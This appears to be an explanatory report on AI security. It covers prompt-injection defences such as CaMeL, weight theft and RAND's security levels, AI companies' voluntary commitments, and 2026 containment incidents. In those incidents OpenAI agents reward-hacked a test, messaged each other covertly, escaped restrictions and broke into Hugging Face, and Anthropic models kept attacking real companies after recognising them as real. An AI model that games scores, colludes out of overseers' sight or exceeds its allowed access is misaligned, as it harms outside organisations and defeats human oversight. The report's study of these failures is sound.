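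The argument's weakness is that it covers only some models. The proof needs a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds inside, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptographic systems have often looked contrived until somebody used them. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a fair reason for caution. But the theorem only rules out a filter that works for every possible model, and a company needs one that works for its own. The proof therefore does not establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle.

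So a company can't expect a general proof that its model will refuse every harmful request. These results don't show how hard it would be to attack a real, well-protected model, and the tests with human experts are still better evidence of that.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

Both papers on filters deal with the difficulty of judging what a text means. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids most of that difficulty by tracking where each piece of text came from, which ordinary software can do reliably.

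The idea goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models so that it could read his email without obeying instructions in it. A "privileged" model takes the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads anything from outside. That reading is left to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and so can't act. When DeepMind's design came out, Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it ended two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

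An attacker who can't change the plan may still be able to change the data that the plan uses, so CaMeL adds a layer of ordinary code called the interpreter. In an example slightly adapted from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

1. The privileged model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program with three steps, which are to fetch the messages, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
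2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them as untrusted, since anyone could have written them.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. The interpreter expects an address at this point and nothing else.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came out of untrusted text. Other labels record who may read each piece of data.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which is a fixed rule that allows or denies the action.

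Now suppose one of the messages is from a criminal and contains a hidden instruction to forward him the whole inbox. The privileged model never sees the instruction, so the program still has the same three steps, and none of them forwards the inbox. Even if the instruction fools the quarantined model, that model can't send email. The most it can do is return the criminal's address instead of Bob's.

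This protection holds however cleverly the criminal words the attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes CaMeL in a small formal language and proves a property called noninterference, meaning that no change to untrusted data can affect a value still labelled trusted. In the paper's email example, the proof guarantees that an injected instruction can't alter the subject or body. It doesn't cover the recipient's address, which came from an untrusted email and is therefore labelled untrusted.

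If the policy allows untrusted recipients, the criminal may learn that there is a meeting at 3pm. If the policy forbids them, the assistant refuses to send the message even when the address really is Bob's. The developer could have the assistant ask the user to confirm each address, but a user who gets many such questions may stop reading them.

It matters that the interpreter is ordinary code, because attackers can get a model to break its own rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a chatbot's instructions. Used alone, each defence that relied on a model failed within 300 rounds of ten attempts, while a fixed rule in separate code let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts.

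That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule blocked any answer that repeated text from the secret instructions, and the researchers detected leaks by searching the answers for much the same text, so a disguised secret could have escaped both checks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends. The experiment does support the narrower point that persuasion cannot create exceptions to a fixed rule.

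### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

Debenedetti and colleagues reported in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. Later tests have found a larger loss of performance.

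In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that one agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model at each level of protection. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
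|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this table without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the best models no longer need it. The benchmark uses a limited set of attacks, and in large-scale tests, adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model tested. GPT-5.5's resistance is learned, so a new attack may get past it, whereas CaMeL's protection of the plan would hold against new wording too.

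In a separate test with 112 professional tasks and no attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write its whole program before seeing what the tools return. CaMeL worked reasonably well only after the researchers added exact descriptions of each tool's output. The drop was smaller for stronger models, so it may continue to shrink as models improve.

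These tests measured only whether an attacker could change the plan. They left out the policies because the researchers thought any particular choice of policies would be arbitrary. Nikolaou and colleagues switched policies on in a test of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In another 22, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably do better on these. The policies blocked most of the remaining 26, even though there was no attacker. A bank might accept this in its payment system, but someone who wants help with her inbox would probably turn the policies off.

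The guarantee can also fail when a company links several protected agents together, as the 0.5% and 0.4% in the table show. Each agent treats a request from the agent above it as if it came from the user. If that request includes text from an email or a website, the text arrives without its "untrusted" label, and the next agent may obey it. Every attack that still succeeded worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such chain of agents has this weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their extension sends outside data through a separate channel with its labels attached. This lowered the success rate on the 112 professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

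Even in a single agent, untrusted data can determine which of the plan's options the agent carries out. If a user says "delete the booking if the client has cancelled", a forged cancellation gets the booking deleted. An email can also contain lies, which the quarantined model may repeat in a summary. And a proof about a design doesn't automatically hold for the software that implements it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of Python, the programming language CaMeL relies on, make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows.

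CaMeL's largest gap is that it trusts the user's request completely, since that request is what it protects from interference. If the user asks for a text message that looks as if it came from a bank, the privileged model plans the job and no label makes the interpreter block it. As He and colleagues explain, a system facing a jailbreak should often refuse the user, but one facing prompt injection should finish the user's task and ignore the attacker's. A defence against prompt injection that simply refuses has therefore failed as well.

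A defense backed by a proof exists for prompt injection but not for misuse. Defending against prompt injection can rely on who wrote each sentence, which software can record. Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, and often on what the person intends to do with the answer, which no label can record.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover harm in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification, provided the world model is accurate. The verifier may instead produce a weaker result, such as an upper limit on the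 probability of harm.

A simple example is an AI that controls the valves of a chemical plant. The world model is a set of equations for pressure and temperature, the specification is that the pressure never exceeds a certain value, and the verifier checks that no sequence of the AI's commands can break this rule. Nobody has to understand how the AI chooses its commands or trust whoever found the proof, since a short, simple program can check the proof.

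Nikolaou and colleagues built something similar on a very small scale. Their system, CaMeLoT, takes the program that CaMeL's privileged model has written and turns it into a map of all the steps the program could take. The map does the job of the world model. The specification consists of rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. One rule reads

AG(call_update_password ⇒ password_trusted)

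and means that at every step on every possible path, if the program changes the password, the new password comes from a trusted source. A standard checking tool goes through the whole map before the assistant does anything. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, the privileged model gets the path back and tries to repair its plan.

The system caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for an imaginary security team, including one that cut a computer off from the network without approval. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the comparison wasn't meant to be even, because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

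CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, since some depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who will have access to a shared file when the program runs. It also simplifies loops, so it may block some safe plans. In the test with 97 harmless tasks, 22 plans passed the checks of both CaMeL and CaMeLoT but failed to do what the user had asked, because the rules were correct but incomplete. That gap is manageable for a rule like "never change the password to something a stranger supplied", but nobody knows how to write "never help anyone cause serious harm" in temporal logic.

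Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on this problem and on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that no adequate description exists for the most serious threats. Engineers have good equations for a pressure vessel, but biologists have nothing comparable for how a new molecule affects a human body, let alone for how advice affects a society.

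Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete, because it can allow for the worst plausible outcome where the science is uncertain. They also say AI systems could help write the models and find the proofs, which has so far taken experts years. These are reasonable answers for power grids, medical devices and chemical plants, where people already know most of the rules. They are much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because a model that allowed for everything the chatbot's users might do with an answer would rule out most answers.

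Researchers could instead try to verify the large model directly, but existing tools for verifying neural networks usually prove modest statements, for example that an image classifier will give the same answer for a particular photograph if each pixel changes by no more than a tiny amount. An annual competition for these tools has included a network with about 138 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, over a thousand times as many. Faster tools may narrow this gap, but researchers would still need a precise statement to prove, and a statement about pixels is far easier to write than one about whether a model gives dangerous help.

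### What developers and security agencies expect

The developers don't promise a complete solution. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that attacks on its browser assistant succeeded about 1% of the time, adding that this was still a meaningful risk and that no such assistant is immune. In 2026 Anthropic used a safety margin and a scale for grading jailbreaks, which suggests that it doesn't expect to eliminate them.

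Also in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained why it thinks prompt injection may never go away completely. In a similar attack on website databases, called SQL injection, a visitor typed commands into a form meant for data. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives instructions and data together as one stream of text. The Centre therefore advises companies to limit the damage a model can do when an attack succeeds.

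These statements are about the model, so they don't conflict with CaMeL's proofs, which rely on restoring the separation outside it. The developer loses flexibility as a result. A paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations collects several designs of this kind. According to its summary, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". Companies sell agents largely on the promise that they can do almost anything, so many will be reluctant to accept such limits unless customers or regulators insist.

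Other researchers think companies are building the wrong kind of AI. In 2025, Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals and take no actions. It could check the plans of less trustworthy agents and block any dangerous plans.

Ball and colleagues object that the Scientist AI is another filter, so their results apply to it. If it is weaker than the agent, some harmful prompts may get past it. If it is equally capable, they ask why anyone would still use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that people may want an AI that acts for them but prefer to have its plans judged by one that has no goals of its own. The objection about weaker filters is harder to dismiss, although it again depends on how closely real agents resemble the contrived models in the proof. A company deciding what to release this year can't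 wait for this to be settled. It can separate instructions from data where an agent handles money or private files, but its safeguards against misuse by its own users can only make that misuse harder.

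## Can companies protect the weights and contain their own systems?

Leading AI companies can probably protect their weights from ordinary criminals, but they can't yet keep out a major intelligence service that has made stealing them a priority. In the summer of 2026 they also failed to contain some of their own models. Most of those failures began with ordinary lapses, such as an internet connection that should have been off. The models' behaviour once they got out is a harder problem, because nobody knows how to train it away reliably.

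### What a thief gets

Classifiers and account monitoring run on the company's servers, so they can't prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights, so a stolen copy retains it, but the thief can remove it with a little more training. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, explained in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his group had done this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

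Stolen weights are also cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief pays only the running cost. He also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but many employees know it, and he may be able to infer it from the weights.

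By RAND's count, the weights of a leading model had leaked for good at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice. Its examples are Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker a system at each level could probably stop.

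| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
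| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; eight independent layers |

A model's weights are only as secure as the least protected route to them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct routes, including software flaws, physical break-ins and the recruitment of employees. It summarizes a RAND study co-written by the chief executive of Irregular, a security company. RAND warns that extra spending on one route doesn't make up for a gap in another. An attacker can steal the weights from a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server, even if the company has secured every other copy.

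A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 12 days to copy a single terabyte, and at a tenth of that speed nearly four months, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The right limit is hard to set because a popular chatbot has to send out a great deal of text.

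The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. At the extremes, some believed that SL3 would stop every attacker, and others that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of staff with access to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's descriptions of SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed opinion and much less settled than those of SL1 and SL2.

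To reach SL5, a company would have to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. It would restrict data transfers so tightly that even authorised staff couldn't carry much out of the room. It would write its own software or buy it from an extremely reliable source, and when something broke, it would accept a longer outage rather than plug in an outside device. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". One obstacle was that engineers still had to develop locked hardware that could run a model for the public without exposing its weights. RAND expected that companies would probably need help from national security agencies, and that some of the work would take years.

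### Where the companies stand

Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most leading companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. He thought SL5 needed no new fundamental science but might take five years to develop, and he guessed it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this would fall behind rivals that didn't, so he doubted that any company would reach SL5 on commercial incentives alone.

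*Security*, a later talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. It added that the companies don't state this publicly.

The companies' own statements are harder to place on the scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its security mainly against skilled non-state attackers, an aim that roughly matches SL3, and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, and the first it lists is preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models.

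RAND's newer *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is also cautious, saying that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices at the lower levels. The evidence therefore consists of informed guesses, statements of intent and this tentative assessment. None of it comes from an outside auditor who has tested a named company against the five levels, so customers and ministers have no good way to tell which companies have reached SL3.

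Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were mainly concerned with theft of the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, rather than theft of the weights. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns them can train similar weights. Limiting outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because the rival might learn the techniques from a casual conversation at a conference.

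#### The Mythos case

In April 2026, outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it considered the model too good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had given access only to a small number of organisations that run critical infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model.

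Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The group reportedly hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

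Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the weights. It used the model on servers that Anthropic still controlled, so Anthropic could cut off access once it found out. Even so, the case is bad news for weight security. RAND's SL3 requires a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself, and a contractor with a login is the kind of insider that SL3 should stop. In an older example from Ladish, Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter by first targeting the less secure companies among the many that worked on it.

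### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of them. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can withdraw the model after that. Any safeguard meant to survive publication has to be in the weights themselves, where anyone can spend as long as they like trying to remove it.

Some researchers have tried to make such safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer imitates an attacker's retraining during development and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives. Early results were poor. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, noted that methods applied to a finished model had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, where one step is a single update of the weights.

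O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, using a list of terms to flag documents and then a classifier to check the flagged ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. They then simulated an attack by retraining the models on text about biological threats.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the earlier methods had withstood, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. It makes sense that filtering lasts longer, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and an attacker only needs to uncover it. To undo filtering, the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

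However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject without reducing its ability to understand text about it. The models were also very small by current standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

Filtering training data probably also works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a useful model, but much of the knowledge that helps a model find security flaws also makes it a good programmer.

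Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can delay misuse. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That lag is an average for general ability, so open models could gain a particular dangerous skill sooner or much later. But four months is a short time for hospitals and water companies to fix every flaw that a model with such a skill can find.

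The same lag makes theft less attractive. Someone who steals weights gains about four months over someone who waits for a free equivalent, which is hardly worth the trouble for a fraudster. Those months may be worth a great deal to a state in a conflict or to a rival developer, and the gap is larger for models a company uses internally but hasn't released. A company could therefore reasonably reserve its most expensive protection for its newest models and relax it as open models catch up.

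### When the intruder is the company's own model

RAND's third level covers disgruntled employees, who already have access and know the company's systems. A model under test is in a similar position. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and they had been getting around OpenAI's own restrictions since May.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the trouble began during training, when agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving messages for one another in an internal software service, and some found a way to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the incident didn't know how significant it was.

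On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call team advised there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

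Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

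Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack as outsiders in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. Their findings support OpenAI's account of the attack's scale, but the investigation didn't cover the events in training, so they didn't check what OpenAI says about the earlier warnings.

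The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI thinks they were mainly looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They gained nothing from trying to cheat. Many already had the hidden answer and were trying to get around a second check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include.

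Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the model finds an unintended way to get a high score. OpenAI found that reward hacking had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it.

#### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three models and three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

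Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its test partner, Irregular, had left the connection live. The models treated real companies as part of the exercise and attacked them. They didn't need advanced methods because the companies had weaknesses such as poor passwords.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into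 one, then stopped because of evidence that the target was real.

Anthropic described these incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the model the right aims. It has since become less confident, writing in a later assessment that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The July explanation is also incomplete because of another case. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

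#### Lapses and missing techniques

Agents under test at Meta and Google also reached outside systems between July and September. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are the most useful for identifying causes because those two companies explained in detail what went wrong.

| Case | Lapse in known practice | Behaviour that training didn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July | Staff let the test continue after an alarm; many tests shared one login | Agents cheated, cooperated without permission and attacked an outside company |
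| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nobody checked that the internet connection was off | Continued after recognising that the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Published harmful software after dismissing signs that the internet was real |
| Anthropic's research model | Same | Broke into a real system, but stopped on realising that it was real |
| Mythos 5 at the UK institute | None evident, since the access was deliberate | Took unauthorised actions |

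Known practice was not followed in four of the five cases. Following it would have prevented Anthropic's three, because a model with no connection to outside systems can't attack them. OpenAI's case is less clear, since its agents used flaws that nobody knew about. But security engineers assume that such flaws exist, so they build several independent barriers and investigate alarms. OpenAI would probably have prevented the July attack if it had stopped the test in June and worked out what the agents were doing.

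OpenAI could also have used safeguards it already had. It later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the incident, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. Testers have good reason to switch off safeguards that block a model, because they want to measure what it can do, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts a person.

The last column is where techniques are missing. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is a large improvement, but as a rough illustration, a hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would leave seven, and one may be enough to get in. Anthropic has added a pre-release test that imitates the July conditions, with a faulty setup and a task that has no permitted solution.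 The test will help catch that behaviour, but perhaps not new kinds. Anthropic calls this area "unsettled science" and says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### How much is research, and how much is money and discipline?

Weight security depends mostly on money and discipline. Many organisations outside AI already use much of what RAND recommends at the lower levels. Even for SL5, the top level, RAND left out any measure that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, so what remains is a lot of development work. The clearest technical priority is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data protected from the rest of the machine even while processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on its importance, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for this use. The SL5 Task Force has since been trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according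 to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, while the companies' security teams look for improvements that won't slow development down.

Securing published weights is mainly a research problem, and filtering is the most promising partial answer so far. Containment depends on both research and company discipline. Of the five cases in the table, three needed only discipline, OpenAI's needed discipline and better training methods, and the British one mainly needed better training methods. Nobody can say when those methods will arrive, so companies will have to rely on isolation and monitoring, and accept slower, more expensive tests.

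Knowing more about security won't necessarily make companies more disciplined about it. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's study, is the chief executive of Irregular, the partner whose test environment had an open connection that Anthropic's models found. Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

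## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary commitments, and the largest developers have a better record than the rest. Most companies have published too little for outsiders to judge whether they have kept several of their promises, including the one to protect model weights. Four leading developers have since weakened or withdrawn the most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model if they couldn't make it safe enough.

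### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments on whether they had kept them. The commitments set no standard for success. For example, the companies agreed to red-team their models but didn't say how much. The researchers therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator, and zero if they didn't.

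In the third commitment, for example, the companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. A company could claim to have done this by spending almost any amount. The White House text gives a little more detail below that heading, and Wang and colleagues turned that detail into three indicators.

| What the companies promised | What counted as evidence | Who provided it |
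|---|---|---|
| To keep the weights in a suitably secure environment | Controls designed for the weights, not just general cybersecurity | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| To run a programme for detecting insider threats | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| To limit access to staff whose jobs require it | Limits on access to the weights, not just to code or data | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

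The researchers applied these criteria quite literally. Anthropic missed the third point because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they covered the weights. It earned the second because the same policy indicated that the company had an insider-risk programme.

Two researchers scored every company on every indicator separately. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. If two people who have studied the text closely disagree about a quarter of the cases, a company can easily persuade itself that it has done enough. Meta, for instance, says it kept its promise to share information about risks by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for that, because they counted only information that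 went beyond what the public could already see. (Meta got the point anyway, as a member of the Frontier Model Forum.)

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since membership of the Forum counted as evidence for two indicators. But those two points out of 30 can explain at most 7 percentage points of the 33-point gap.

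Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. Many got full marks because they don't make such products, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models can do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them.

Some of the lowest scores were for the commitments closest to security. Companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks listed in the pledge. The average was 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The figures for protecting weights count Palantir, a data-analysis company, as a zero. The paper's tables give Palantir full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and reduces the number of companies on zero to 10.

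### What a low score means

A company may guard its weights well without saying so publicly. Only the sixth of the eight commitments promised public reports, so keeping quiet about an insider-threat programme broke no promise. The company may also have had a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief.

Wang and colleagues accept both points. They reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably say more without putting their models at risk. They also think it fair to judge companies on public evidence when the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency.

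The reply is partly convincing, because a company can say that it has a programme for detecting insiders without revealing how the programme catches them. This shows that the silent companies could have said more, but it doesn't show that they had done nothing. The 17% is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders knew about weight security than of how bad that security was.

Some of the zeros are also less alarming than they look. Meta and Nvidia scored zero on weight security, but the researchers judged them on flagship models whose weights the companies had published, so those weights needed protection only until release.

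High scores need the same caution, because a company could earn a point by describing a practice that nobody had checked. The commitments also left out some important risks. Companies promised to test whether models could copy themselves or misuse tools, but not to keep the models contained during those tests. Nobody could therefore have predicted the break-in at Hugging Face from OpenAI's first place in the ranking.

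In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their commitments, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems, which broadly matches their own results.

Neither study shows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, even though both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for what the first group already did in its normal business. If so, the first group scored higher partly because of which companies chose to sign early, rather than because signing changed what they did.

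### Did companies publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul?

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check, because one had a visible result and a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

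METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early list from when xAI's framework was still a draft, names 11 companies that had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Seven others had published nothing that METR counted, but one of them, Nvidia, has since published a framework, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 companies.

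*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported in November 2025 that eight of the 20 signatories had still not kept the promise months after the deadline, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). In mid-2026, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral, the leading French developer, still had no full framework.

Publishing a document was only part of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, said that most of the original 16 companies had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both appear on METR's list.

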